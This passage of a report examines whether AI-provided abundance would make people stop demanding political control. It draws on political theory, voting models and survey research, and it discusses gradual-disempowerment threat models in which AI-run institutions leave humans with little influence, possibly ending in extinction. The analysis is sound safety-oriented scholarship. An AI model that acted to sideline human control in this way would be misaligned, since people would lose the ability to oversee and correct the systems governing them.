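# Whether material abundance pacifies demands for human control

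## Comfort, influence and the terms of the question

Most writing on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether people will keep their jobs, incomes and safety. A smaller body of work covers the loss of influence. If AI systems did nearly all the work and provided generously for people, a population could be comfortable yet have almost no say in how the economy, the state or the AI systems themselves operate. Would people in that position press for influence or settle for comfort? Nobody has seen such a society, but political economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied parts of the problem for decades, usually in research on oil money, pensions or workplaces.

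A hypothetical woman of forty lives in a country of this kind. A monthly payment covers her rent, food and travel, with some money left over. An AI system caught her thyroid disease early and manages the treatment. Other systems write the series she watches and keep her company in the evenings. She has not worked for nine years because no employer has a use for her, and she pays no taxes, so no ministry depends on her for revenue. She still votes, but the administration is too complex for ministers of any party to redirect, so her life stays the same whoever wins. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, describes much the same life on its blog, also puts "elections" in quotation marks, and calls it a human zoo. That label is a judgement that the facts of the case do not supply, and they do not show whether the woman minds.

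### The basic terms

Material abundance is a state in which nearly everyone can meet their needs and most ordinary wants whether or not they work. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes wondered what people would do once they had solved the economic problem of scarcity. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) revives this worry for the "radical abundance" some AI researchers expect. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a century's worth of technological progress might more than double average incomes, and robotic labour could raise them dramatically again, with thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person who wanted them. The paper adds that nothing guarantees these gains will be broadly shared, so the "nearly everyone" in the definition is an assumption rather than a forecast.

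Abundance in this sense would not end scarcity. *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that land, energy and human time would remain limited however cheap design or medical advice became. Somebody would still have to decide where the next power station goes and who gets the house by the lake, and people would still disagree about many such decisions.

Provision means goods, services or money that people receive without having to work for them. The woman's monthly payment is provision, and so is a bowl of soup from a charity kitchen, so provision can exist without abundance. Rentier states have long relied on provision. They live mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, and distribute more money to their citizens than they collect from them in taxes.

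The political terms need more careful definition because everyday speech runs them together. Demand for control is the wish to have a say in collective decisions, together with the readiness to act on that wish. Someone who tells a pollster she would like more influence, but would make no effort to get it, has very little demand for control. Voice is the economist Albert Hirschman's word for any attempt to change what an institution does by complaint, vote, protest or organisation, as opposed to leaving it. With a shop or a club, leaving is usually easier than voice, which takes time and effort and sometimes money. The woman in the example has plenty of time for voice, but if every country has the same systems, she can't get away from them by leaving.

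Leverage is the ability to make those who decide worse off, for example by striking, withholding taxes, voting them out or rebelling. It is narrower than power, which Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. A person can have voice without leverage. The woman may write to the ministry every morning, but a strike by people without jobs would leave nobody worse off.

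Finally, acquiescence means not contesting an arrangement. This report uses the word because it describes conduct without implying a motive.

### Losing a share while gaining wealth

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as institutions come to need them less, without any AI system plotting to seize it. The woman's position matches what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which people keep or gain wealth in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, the more severe degree, people can no longer secure even their basic needs.

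They remark that prosperity may mask the shift in power. People whose incomes rise every year get no obvious signal that anything has gone wrong, because the loss is in their share of the total, which a bank statement doesn't show. Similarly, many of the landed families of nineteenth-century Britain stayed rich, and some grew richer, while manufacturers and then a mass electorate took over the running of the country. But their influence passed to other human beings, who still needed someone to supply food and land.

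The milder condition can also lead to the worse one. A population with no influence keeps its comforts only as long as whoever or whatever controls the resources keeps supplying them, and a good life for billions of people takes a lot of land and energy that could be used for other things. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction or something like it. A reader can accept the distinction between the two conditions without accepting this prediction, which is a much stronger claim than that relative disempowerment exists.

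Handing decisions to machines is not in itself disempowerment of either degree, since people routinely delegate to surgeons, pension funds and civil servants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from disempowerment by whether people can still change the objectives, rules and authority of whoever acts for them. It defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have realistic means to restore it. People in that state could still hold formal authority, as the woman still has her ballot. The paper also puts human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence), but acknowledges that this number does not show how influence is distributed among people. This is a serious gap, because a middling score could describe a country where everyone has some influence or one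 where a few hundred owners of AI systems have nearly all of it, and the woman's position would be very different in the two.

### Four reasons for silence

Suppose she never complains. An observer might conclude that the payment has bought her consent, but Weber had already listed other possibilities. People may feign loyalty for opportunistic reasons, or obey out of material self-interest. They may also submit from sheer helplessness, because they see no acceptable alternative. For the present question four reasons matter most:

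- **Contentment:** she likes the arrangement and wants no change.
- **Resignation:** she would like a say and believes that trying is useless.
- **Fear:** she would like a say and expects punishment if she asks for it.
- **Lack of means:** she would act, but has no working vote, union, court or strike to act through.

All four reasons look the same from outside until conditions change. A cut in provision and an end to repression are especially useful for telling them apart. The predictions below assume that each reason operates alone, but real populations will have a mixture of them.

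| Reason for silence | If provision falls | If repression ends |
|---|---|---|
| Contentment | Protest, aimed first at getting the benefit back | Little changes |
| Resignation | More grievance, not much more action | Little at first; more after somebody visibly wins something |
| Fear | Private anger grows, public conduct barely moves until others move | A sudden surge |
| Lack of means | Anger and perhaps scattered unrest, without effect on decisions | Freer talk, still without effect on decisions |

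The two tests separate contentment from fear fairly well, but they are poor at telling resignation from lack of means. A better test for that is to give people a binding way to influence decisions, such as a referendum. People who lacked only the means will use it at once, while resigned people will wait until they have seen it work.

The surge in the row on fear comes from Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*. He argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their desire for change as long as the opposition seems weak, which he called preference falsification. Because everyone judges the opposition's strength by what others show in public, the government looks secure. Then a minor event makes the opposition appear slightly larger, a few more people express their views openly, others follow, and support for the government can suddenly collapse. The fall of the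 East European governments in 1989 is the usual illustration. The theory is hard to test in advance because it explains long silence and its sudden end about equally well. Still, it gives a strong reason to distrust calm streets and opinion polls wherever speaking out is risky.

The classic study of resignation comes from a coal valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where outside companies owned the land and the minerals. The political sociologist John Gaventa went there to find out why people stayed quiet despite glaring inequality. In *Beyond the prepositions*, Gaventa (2020) recounts that the local elite's power worked at three levels, a scheme he took from the theorist Steven Lukes. The elite shaped decisions over resources to its own advantage, came to keep issues that threatened it off the agenda, and over time instilled a sense of powerlessness and acceptance. In the terms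 used here, the first two took away people's means and the third produced resignation, or in extreme cases something that could be mistaken for contentment, with people defending the order that kept them down.

The people of the valley were desperately poor, so comfort did not cause their silence. If people can fall silent without being well off, then silence among the well-off does not by itself show that comfort produced it.

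The valley was also less silent than it seemed. James Scott, an anthropologist and political scientist, objected that Gaventa had overlooked resistance that people hid from elites and researchers. Gaventa (2018) returned to the valley in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* and accepted much of this criticism. By then the area had two large community organisations fighting destructive mining and unequal taxation, as well as land trusts and direct-action groups. In the same four counties, about 80% of voters had backed Donald Trump in 2016. Someone who looked only at presidential elections would have missed the local challenges to corporate control, and someone who looked only at those challenges could just as easily have missed how the area voted.

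Habit doesn't fit neatly under any of the four reasons. Weber used the term "discipline" for prompt and automatic obedience that comes from habituation. A person born into the arrangement may never have formed a view of it, and both tests would be slow to reveal anything about her. Weber also doubted that material interest alone holds an order together. He thought that a ruler's relation with his staff is fairly unstable when they obey only for gain, and that those in authority always try to cultivate a belief in their legitimacy as well. He was writing about officials, not the general public, and an administration that runs on AI might have few human officials to keep loyal.

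### Control over a life and a share in government

The woman in the example decides where she lives, whom she sees and which treatments she refuses. She has a great deal of control over her own life, probably more than most people who have ever lived, but she lacks a share in collective control, meaning a part in setting the rules that everyone lives under. Conversely, a factory hand in Victorian Manchester who had just gained the vote had some share in governing the country but almost no say over his own working day.

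She has lost her share in collective control, which came from belonging to a body of people whose joint decisions were binding. Those decisions no longer bind. The loss is easy to misdescribe, because one ballot among thirty million never gave her much influence on its own. Material provision does not restore collective control, though money and free time do widen personal control. Whether people accept personal control in place of collective control is an empirical question, and a study that asks respondents only how free they feel in their own lives cannot settle it.

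Personal control can also fail. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines "situational disempowerment" among individual users of AI assistants, who may, for instance, act against their own values. The paper distinguishes this from simple deference and suggests how it could lead to a collective loss of control. Before people compete with AI systems that work alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects values that their human members do not hold, then important economic and cultural work drifts away from human values without anyone having decided that it should.

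### Prediction, judgement and the limit of the evidence

Whether people will press for control is a predictive question, and answering it does not settle the evaluative question of whether it would be bad if they did not. People might press hard for control and then use it badly. They might also stay quiet and still have lost something, particularly if they had come to want only what they could get. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that even measuring influence requires evaluative judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

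One of three competing predictions is that people who are well provided for stop asking for power. The second is that comfort makes people demand more of a say. The third is that bargaining power decides the outcome, whatever people want.

All three have to draw on societies unlike the one in question, because no society has yet been both abundant and independent of human labour. Welfare states depend on taxes from people who work, and the Gulf monarchies, which come closest in comfort, depend on millions of foreign workers. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) instead studies people who already live without paid work. It uses those who come into sudden wealth as a stand-in for life after abundance, and financially dependent spouses as a stand-in for a population that relies on centralised AI production or on the state. Such comparisons call for care, because the paper also finds that unemployed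 people's wellbeing can rise when they reach retirement age, with no change in income or routine, so the social standing attached to a life without work matters apart from the money.

The analogies suit that paper's subject, wellbeing, better than they suit politics. A dependent spouse can go to court and can often leave. A lottery winner votes alongside millions of employees whose taxes the state needs, and shares whatever protection their leverage secures. Existing evidence can show how people respond to comfort, idleness or a loss of bargaining power, but mostly one at a time. Any claim about how they would respond to all three together, for a lifetime, in a society where most people do not work, is an extrapolation.

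## The view that well-provided people stop asking for power

The belief that comfort makes people politically quiet is much older than the welfare state. Its classic statement is by Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described a kind of oppression he could not name. "Despotism" and "tyranny" seemed wrong to him because this power would torment nobody. It would protect people, foresee their needs, arrange their pleasures and run their main affairs, until nothing remained but to "spare them all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

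In Tocqueville's account, people stop asking for power because they get out of practice at making decisions, not because they trade obedience for comfort. Each decision the administration takes over leaves them one fewer occasion to use their own judgement, and in time they lose the ability. Tocqueville therefore worried more about control over small matters than over great ones. A ruler who demands obedience on a few important occasions burdens few people and reminds them that they are subjects. An administration that settles the details of daily life interferes with everybody every day, but never badly enough to provoke resistance, and eventually people stop exercising their will at all.

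Tocqueville expected these people to go on voting, though. He thought his contemporaries wanted to be led and also to stay free, and that electing their own guardians let them feel they had managed both. They would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then return to it. In his account, people still want control, but the ritual of voting satisfies that wish.

*The Despotism of Democratic Nations*, a reprint from June 1956, records that the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek recommended Tocqueville's chapter that year for its insight into "the psychological effects of the modern welfare state". But Tocqueville treats comfort as only one cause of submission. Fortunes in his democracy are small and the pleasures petty, and people are easy to manage largely because they live apart, each caring only for family and friends. His remedies were associations, a free press and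 strong courts, which would be odd choices if comfort were the only cause. He called a constitution with elections at the top and absolute rule everywhere below a "short-lived monster", and thought the nation would either build freer institutions or submit to a single master.

The Roman version of the argument has less evidence behind it. In the early second century the satirist Juvenal wrote that a people who had once handed out offices and military commands now wanted only bread and circuses. Yet he dated their indifference from the time when they no longer had votes to sell, so even in his account the loss of power came first. The historian Paul Veyne argued in *Bread and Circuses* (1976) that emperors and local notables paid for grain and games to display their rank and generosity, not to distract people from politics. The games didn't reliably keep people quiet either. According to the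 ancient historian Josephus, a crowd at the races in AD 41 begged the emperor Caligula to lower taxes, and he had soldiers kill those who shouted.

### Satisfied needs and empty polling stations

Tocqueville described citizens who lose the use of their will. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher who had emigrated to the United States, thought that people in rich industrial societies kept their will but had come to want whatever suited the system. His argument starts from the point that refusing to go along with the system looks useless while living standards are rising, especially if a person would lose money or political standing by refusing.

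Marcuse argued that the system produces many of the needs it satisfies. Cars, televisions and hi-fi sets bring habits and attitudes with them, and people who enjoy these goods become attached to the system that supplies them. He thought that a worker and his boss who watched the same programme and visited the same resorts still belonged to different classes, but that both now had the wants that kept the existing order in place. He called a need "false" if particular interests impose it on people and satisfying it stops them from seeing what is wrong with their society. He granted that the resulting way of life was "much better than before", and thought it blocked change for that reason.

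One objection is that Marcuse overrated the power of the media. He replied that the conditioning had begun long before broadcasting, and that the new element was a shrinking contrast between the needs people could satisfy and those they could not. A harder question is who should decide which needs are false. Marcuse left this to individuals "in the last analysis", but only once they were free. Until then, he would not accept their answers as their own. That makes his theory very hard to test, because on his view a worker who says he is happy is evidence that the conditioning works.

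Marcuse also gives only limited support to the view that abundance without jobs would pacify people, because the people in his book still do stupefying work that technology has made unnecessary. He thought that ending the compulsion to earn a living would be one of civilisation's greatest achievements, and that central control of production could make individual autonomy possible if production served vital needs. On his account, a population without jobs might be freer or even more docile, depending on who shaped its wants.

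American political scientists of the period saw much the same calm and mostly approved of it. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset suggested in *Political Man* (1960) that nonvoting in Western democracies might now reflect the stability of the system and the decline of major social conflicts. He also mentioned cross-pressures, loyalties that pull a voter in opposite directions, as when a trade unionist buys a house in a conservative suburb. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, described an average citizen who gets more out of his job, his club or his holiday plans than out of politics. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas later called a similar retreat into private life "civic privatism". An essay for E-International Relations summarises a newer version by the political scientist Mark Franklin, who argues that turnout fell after the 1960s because elections mattered less once class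 tensions and the dispute over the welfare state had eased. The essay notes that Franklin suggests no way to measure how much an election matters.

American voter turnout fell as the country grew richer, which seems to support Lipset, but party organisations also became much less effective at getting people to the polls. According to The American Prospect, average turnout in presidential elections outside the South was about fourteen percentage points higher from 1840 to 1896 than from 1900 to 1984. A comparison over so long a period can't separate the effect of the enormous growth in wealth from that of weaker party organisations.

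Surveys of nonvoters' opinions are more informative. Reiter (1979), in *Why Is Turnout Down?*, found that at every income level, American nonvoters in the 1970s were more likely than voters to express dissatisfaction with the political system. The fall in turnout since 1960 had occurred mainly among whites with low incomes and little education. *The Decline of Electoral Participation in America*, using surveys from the 1952 to 1980 presidential elections, traced between two-thirds and seven-tenths of the drop in presidential turnout to weaker party loyalty and a declining belief that government responds to citizens. People who stop voting because they no longer expect government to respond are resigned, in the sense defined earlier, rather than content.

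Jack Walker, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, had already challenged the idea that apathy showed satisfaction. In *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, Walker (1966) noted that violent repression had long kept Black Americans out of politics and that the parties offered them almost meaningless alternatives. He also cited a study of Atlanta and of Cambridge, Maryland, where crime in Black neighbourhoods dropped substantially during the civil rights protests. He thought that people with no political outlet for their frustration might have been expressing it in other parts of life. Evidence from two cities can't establish that, but it is a reason to look at more than voting before calling a population content.

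The political scientist Nelson Polsby had warned against the opposite mistake. An observer who assumes that quiet people have unspoken grievances may simply be attributing his own middle-class values to them. The warning is fair, but it doesn't prevent an observer from mistaking fear for contentment. Given both men's arguments, silence has no default explanation, and whether it amounts to consent is a further question.

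### The arithmetic of taking part

The economist Anthony Downs supplied a mechanism that needs neither weakened wills nor false needs. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) he treated voting as a decision in which people weigh benefits against costs. Analyses of this kind tended to conclude that voting usually costs more than it returns, which is embarrassing for a theory of why people vote. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, tried to repair it by adding a term for civic duty. In their version a person takes part if

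*pB − C + D > 0*

where the letters have these meanings:

- *p* is the probability that this one person's action changes the outcome.
- *B* is how much better the outcome would be for her if her side won than if it lost.
- *C* is the cost of acting, including time, effort, the trouble of learning about the issues and, in some countries, the risk of punishment.
- *D* is whatever she gets from taking part regardless of the result, such as the satisfaction of having done her duty.

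Suppose the woman in the example still has a job and her town is about to elect a council. Her vote has a 1 in 5,000 chance of deciding the result. One party would end a rent subsidy worth $20,000 to her, so *pB* is $4. Voting takes time that she values at $3, and doing her duty is worth $1 to her. The total is $4 - $3 + $1 = $2, so she votes. Then the state starts paying everyone's rent, whichever party wins. The parties still disagree about parks and noise, but that difference is worth $2,500 to her, so *pB* falls to 50 cents and she stays at home.

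She may vote again once she stops working, because she then gives up less by spending an hour at the polling station. If years of living apart from her neighbours then wear away her sense of duty, she will stop voting again.

| Her situation | *pB* | *C* | *D* | Sum | Does she vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She works and could lose her rent subsidy | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 | +$2.00 | Yes |
| The state pays her rent whoever wins | $0.50 | $3.00 | $1.00 | −$1.50 | No |
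| She also has plenty of free time | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.00 | +$0.50 | Yes |
| She also loses her sense of duty | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.00 | −$0.50 | No |

These invented numbers show that the formula does not settle the matter. Free time lowers *C*, *D* may not change, and provision lowers *B* only if it is safe from politics. If the winning party could cut her monthly payment, a woman with no wages would have more at stake in the election than she did as a worker, and *B* would rise.

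In a national election, the size of *B* matters even less if people vote only for themselves. With a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, the same fall from $20,000 to $2,500 lowers *pB* from a fifth of a cent to a fortieth of a cent, and neither amount would get anyone to vote. But if a voter cares about other people and values an outcome at one dollar for each of 30 million fellow citizens, *pB* is $3. Abundance could weaken this motive too, because there would be fewer poor people to vote for. It would have less effect on people who vote over war or religion.

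The evidence for the formula is weaker than its fame suggests. Sanders noted in a later test that Riker and Ordeshook had left the cost term out of their own test, which therefore can't show how free time affects voting. In a 2006 retrospective, also titled *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, Ordeshook conceded that their data on close elections were weak. He added that *D* had raised the question of whether they had made voting rational only by making rationality a tautology. If *D* can take any value, the formula is consistent with any decision to vote or abstain.

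A negative sum can also mean more than one thing. In *Candidate Evaluations and Turnout*, Weisberg and Grofman distinguished three groups of abstainers: those who see little difference between the candidates, those who dislike all of them, and those who find all of them acceptable. Only the last group matches Lipset's satisfied nonvoter.

### Complaint as a response to decline

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supports the view in a different way. When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse at what it does, some people leave, which Hirschman called exit, and others complain, which he called voice. Their choice depends on how easily they can leave, how much they care about quality, how attached they are to the organisation and whether they think complaining will help. His best-known example is the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries.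 The customers who cared most about service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain.

In Hirschman's account, declining service prompts people to leave (exit) or complain (voice). If an AI-run administration improves every year, with better medicine and a larger payment, nothing prompts people to use voice, and it may stay unused for decades. Hirschman thought that easy exit could leave people unskilled at voice, and long satisfaction could plausibly do the same. Tocqueville feared a similar outcome, though he described a gloomier route to it. Hirschman's account also implies that the quiet might end abruptly if service gets worse, because people who can't leave have only voice to turn to, provided they still know how to use it and believe that it can work.

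People may complain even when things improve, because they judge quality against what they expect. A payment that rises by 1% after years of rising by 5% can feel like a cut. Hirschman was also writing about how organisations recover from lapses, so his theory covers people who want back a quality they have lost. It applies less well to people who want something they never had. British suffragettes were not trying to restore an earlier right to vote in parliamentary elections, and some of them were very comfortable. Lady Constance Lytton, an earl's daughter, went to prison for the cause in 1910 disguised as a seamstress, and prison staff force-fed her. Hers is only one case, but it makes it hard to treat the wish for a vote as merely a complaint about material conditions.

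### Wants that provision does not cover

A monthly payment can cover rent, but it doesn't settle what schools teach, when the country goes to war or whether an AI system may overrule a doctor. People disagree about these questions partly because they want different rules for everyone, and paying each person can't give them all the rules they want. People who are provided for might even have more time and attention for these disputes. Provision also creates a new dispute over who sets the payment and what conditions come with it.

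Dahl's explanation of why contented citizens avoid politics is also weaker without paid work. Dahl thought politics looked inefficient to such a citizen because he had better ways to get what he wanted, including, in a passage Walker quotes, "working at his job, earning more money". Without paid work, he loses those two options. Provision may give him much of what he would have bought with his wages, but if he wants something that provision leaves out, he has fewer private alternatives to politics than he would have had in 1961, when Dahl's book came out.

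Defenders of the view can answer that most people don't care enough about such matters to act. That may be right. It is easier to test than Marcuse's or Tocqueville's claim, and it is more modest because it concerns the relative strength of people's wants and makes no claim about their character.

### Observations that would refute the view

The view has to claim that more generous and more secure provision reduces the demand for control when fear, political rights and the chance of success stay the same. Calm in the Gulf monarchies cannot confirm this, because they provide generously and also punish dissent. A few comfortable rebels could not refute it either, since the claim is about a tendency across whole populations. Several other observations would count heavily against it:

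- A government makes provision more generous without changing repression or political rights, and people press for a say as much as before, or more.
- People with secure incomes receive a cheap and binding vote on something that does not affect those incomes, such as the rules for AI systems in schools, and use it as often as people with insecure incomes do.
- Large numbers protest while provision is steady or improving, and demand offices, votes or vetoes. Protest after a cut would not count, because the view predicts that too, but protest that continued after the government had restored the benefit would.
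- Many people accept a smaller payment in exchange for a binding say in how the system works. They would actually have to give up the money.

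## The view that comfort raises the demand for a say

The rival view is that people who no longer worry about rent and food care more about who makes the decisions. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart made the best-known case for it, partly to explain the unrest in France in May 1968. After two decades of fast growth, students and strikers brought the country close to a standstill in the name of an exploited working class, but many of those who wanted upheaval had never been short of money. Inglehart (1971) pointed out in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* that workers on balance moved towards General de Gaulle's party, which stood for order, in the elections that followed, while younger white-collar employees moved to the left.

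Inglehart explained this with two hypotheses. According to the scarcity hypothesis, people attend most to whichever important need they have not yet met. A man lost in a desert thinks about water, and once he has water he thinks about food. Inglehart drew on the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who had ranked human needs from hunger and safety up to belonging, esteem and self-fulfilment. On this account, comfort gives higher priority to a wish for a say that people already have. Inglehart (2008) wrote in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* that virtually everyone aspires to freedom and autonomy, but people rank them below survival while survival is in doubt.

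The socialisation hypothesis adds that people form their basic values before adulthood and mostly keep them. Someone who grew up poor may keep hoarding long after becoming rich. Inglehart therefore expected voters who had grown up in prosperity to appear fifteen or twenty years after it began. The forty-year-old woman in the running example grew up when people needed wages, so the theory predicts little change in her, but much more in a daughter who has never known anyone to worry about paying rent. Because a quiet first generation would not count against the theory, nobody could test it quickly.

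### Four goals on a card

To measure these priorities, interviewers ask people to choose the two most desirable of four goals: keeping order in the nation, giving people more say in important political decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting free speech. Anyone who picks order and prices counts as a materialist, and anyone who picks more say and free speech counts as a postmaterialist. The other four pairs count as mixed. If people chose at random, a sixth would be materialists and a sixth postmaterialists. In the six West European countries that Inglehart's team surveyed in 1970, 30% to 43% of respondents were materialists and 8% to 17% were postmaterialists, depending on the country.

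On average across the six countries, 71% of postmaterialists approved of the recent student demonstrations, compared with 16% of materialists. But this is weak evidence of a demand for control, because people can approve of a demonstration without taking part.

The scoring also obscures some of the demand for a say in government. It classifies a respondent who picks fighting rising prices and giving people more say as mixed, although she has put a say in government ahead of both order and free speech. About half of the people who chose that pair approved of the demonstrations, a rate closer to that of the postmaterialists than to that of the materialists.

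Another drawback of a forced ranking is that people's scores can move towards postmaterialism even if their wish for a say hasn't grown. Suppose a man's concern about prices is 9 out of 10, his concern about order 7, his wish for a say 5 and his concern for free speech 3. His top two are prices and order, so he counts as a materialist. If secure provision then cuts his worry about prices to 1, his top two become order and more say. He has moved a step towards postmaterialism, but his wish for a say is still 5. Abundance could shift a whole population's scores in the same way.

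### Generations and their critics

The age differences in 1970 were very large:

| Country | Materialists, aged 16–24 | Postmaterialists, aged 16–24 | Materialists, aged 65+ | Postmaterialists, aged 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 20% | 29% | 44% | 5% |
| Belgium | 19% | 26% | 45% | 2% |
| Italy | 18% | 28% | 54% | 4% |
| France | 21% | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| West Germany | 21% | 23% | 56% | 2% |
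| Britain | 25% | 14% | 50% | 5% |

The row for Britain is the most informative. Britain had been the richest country in Europe when its pensioners were young, but after the war its economy grew about half as fast as its neighbours'. Inglehart had predicted from this that the gap between young and old would be smallest there, and for the share of postmaterialists it clearly was.

A single survey can't show whether young people will stay postmaterialist or grow out of it. Inglehart's 2008 article followed the same birth cohorts for 35 years and found that they did not become more materialist with age; most ended slightly more postmaterialist than they began. In the early 1970s materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one in the six countries, but as older people died the balance shifted, and by 2006 postmaterialists were slightly ahead. By then the shift had stalled, with people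 born after 1965 no more postmaterialist than those born in the decade before them. Inglehart attributed this to youth unemployment, welfare cuts and stagnant real incomes for most people. He may be right, but the theory becomes hard to refute if its defenders can attribute every pause to a loss of felt security that they have not measured separately.

The critics had other explanations for the scores. The most obvious is inflation, because one of the four goals is fighting rising prices. Inglehart acknowledged that inflation pushes all cohorts towards materialism for a time, but argued that they recover. In 1991 the political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt objected that the card has no option for people whose main worry is unemployment. When prices are stable and jobs are scarce, such people may choose free speech or more say for lack of a better option, so a bad economy can make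 them look postmaterialist.

In *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, Duch and Taylor (1993) analyzed European surveys and reported that economic security during people's formative years had no significant effect on their later postmaterialism scores. In their analysis, the state of the economy at the time of the interview did affect scores, and education explained why younger people scored higher. The effects of age and education are hard to separate. In 1970, 87% of Dutch people aged 16 to 24 had gone beyond primary school, compared with 25% of those over 64.

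Inglehart's figures give some reason to doubt that education alone explains postmaterialism. Young West Germans and young Britons had almost the same schooling by this measure (48% and 47%), yet 23% of the Germans were postmaterialists, compared with 14% of the Britons, and West Germany's economy had grown much faster. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two countries and their school systems differ.

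*Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, which covers a longer run of surveys than Inglehart first had, challenges the socialisation hypothesis in another way. It finds that adults within each generation also became more postmaterialist as Europe prospered. If so, comfort might change the values of people who are already adults, and not only those of their children. *Postmaterialism in world societies* (1999) raises a more basic doubt. It builds on earlier work that had found essentially random patterns of answers to the four items in the United States, and random answers can't reflect anyone's upbringing.

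Newer surveys from Eastern Europe fit the theory only in part. *Materialist and Postmaterialist Value Trajectories and Its Determining Factors* (2025) compares generations in 24 post-communist countries. In most of them, especially the better-off ones, it finds stronger postmaterialist values among people born in the 1990s. But a companion paper, *Trajectories of the Value (re)Production in the First Post-Communist Generation*, reports the opposite of what the scarcity hypothesis predicts. Materialist values still prevail among the young in those better-off countries, while in the poorer ones, only postmaterialist values are growing, helped by close family and community ties.

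### Emancipative values and protest

Christian Welzel, a German political scientist and Inglehart's long-time collaborator, replaced the four-item card with a broader measure. *Why the Future Is Democratic* (Welzel, 2021) defines emancipative values as support for universal freedoms and scores them from 0 to 1. The score combines twelve survey questions, three on each of four themes: equality between women and men; independence as a goal in raising children; tolerance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce; and public voice, meaning free speech and participation in local, workplace and national affairs.

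Only the last theme, public voice, concerns a say in collective decisions. A person who gave the most liberal answers on the other three themes and the least liberal on public voice would score 0.75, so someone can score high while wanting wide personal control and no share in government. This is a serious limitation for studying a society in which AI systems make the public decisions but leave people free to live as they like, because the average score could keep rising without any increase in the demand for a say.

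Emancipative values have a better link to action than the older card does, though. Welzel and Deutsch (2012), in *Emancipative Values and Non-Violent Protest*, found that where these values are widespread, people protest more than their own values would suggest, and their own values have a stronger effect on whether they protest. Wegscheider (2024), in *Capable but Not Empowered*, studied 88 democratic and autocratic regimes and found that the effect of these values on protest also depends on the quality of democracy and on how far pro-autocratic movements mobilise.

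### Disappointment and rising hopes

Inglehart and Welzel describe a slow change between generations, but Albert Hirschman proposed a faster mechanism in *Shifting Involvements* (1982). He thought people swing between private life and public action because each disappoints them in turn. A meal gives pleasure every time, but a refrigerator gives it mainly in the week it arrives, and after that it gives only comfort, which its owner stops noticing. As people spend a larger share of their money on such goods, some conclude that they have been looking for happiness in the wrong place and turn to politics.

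Hirschman also argued that in public action the effort can be part of the reward, as the journey is for a pilgrim. The effort, *C*, would then be added in the formula *pB − C + D* instead of subtracted. For the woman whose rent the state paid regardless of who won, adding the $3 of effort would change the total from −$1.50 to $4.50. The argument fits marching or campaigning better than queuing to vote, and Hirschman thought that voting gave people with strong feelings too little to do.

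His account predicts a cycle, because public life takes more time than people expect and often achieves less, so they return to private life. He doesn't say how long either phase lasts, so almost any sequence of calm and protest could fit the account. He also assumes that consumption will keep disappointing people. AI systems that learned what each person enjoyed and kept varying it might postpone that disappointment for a long time.

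Tocqueville feared that people would become contented and docile, but he also described how improving conditions can make them less willing to accept their grievances. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he observed that France had grown richer in the decades before 1789, and that support for the Revolution was strongest around Paris, where the old order had already weakened most. He argued that people put up with a hardship that seems inevitable but find it unbearable once they can imagine its removal, and that each abuse a government abolishes makes the remaining ones more noticeable. By the same logic, an administration that had cured disease and ended poverty might leave its subjects complaining mainly that they had not been consulted.

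The French case is more complicated than this suggests, because the crowds of 1789 also had an ordinary material grievance. The harvest of 1788 had failed, and bread was very expensive by the following summer. Tocqueville's two views are also easier to reconcile than they seem. In his account, comfort leads to unrest when people can picture another arrangement and to quiet when they can't.

### Wealth and democratic government

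If comfort raised the demand for a say, one might expect dictatorships to become democracies as they grew rich. Rich countries are indeed much more often democratic than poor ones. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi pointed out that this could be because wealth brings about democracy, or because democracies appear for various reasons but survive only where people are well off.

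Their data on 135 countries from 1950 to 1990 suggested that higher incomes helped democracies survive rather than bringing them about. A democracy with an income per head below $1,000 a year, in 1985 dollars, had an expected life of about eight years. No democracy fell in a country with an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. Dictatorships became more likely to give way as incomes rose to about $6,000, but more stable above that level. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes replied in 2003 that many rich countries had become democratic before 1950 and so were missing from the sample of dictatorships. When they extended the data back to the nineteenth century, they found that higher incomes did make transitions to democracy more likely.

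The finding on regime survival is a problem for this view either way. If wealth stabilizes both democracies and dictatorships, the simplest explanation is that comfortable people tend to keep the government they have.

The economists Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, doubted even the basic link. They pointed out that a country's history can make it both rich and democratic. *Income and Democracy* illustrates the problem with the United States and Colombia, which differ in income and also in much else. To remove such differences, they estimated an equation of this form:

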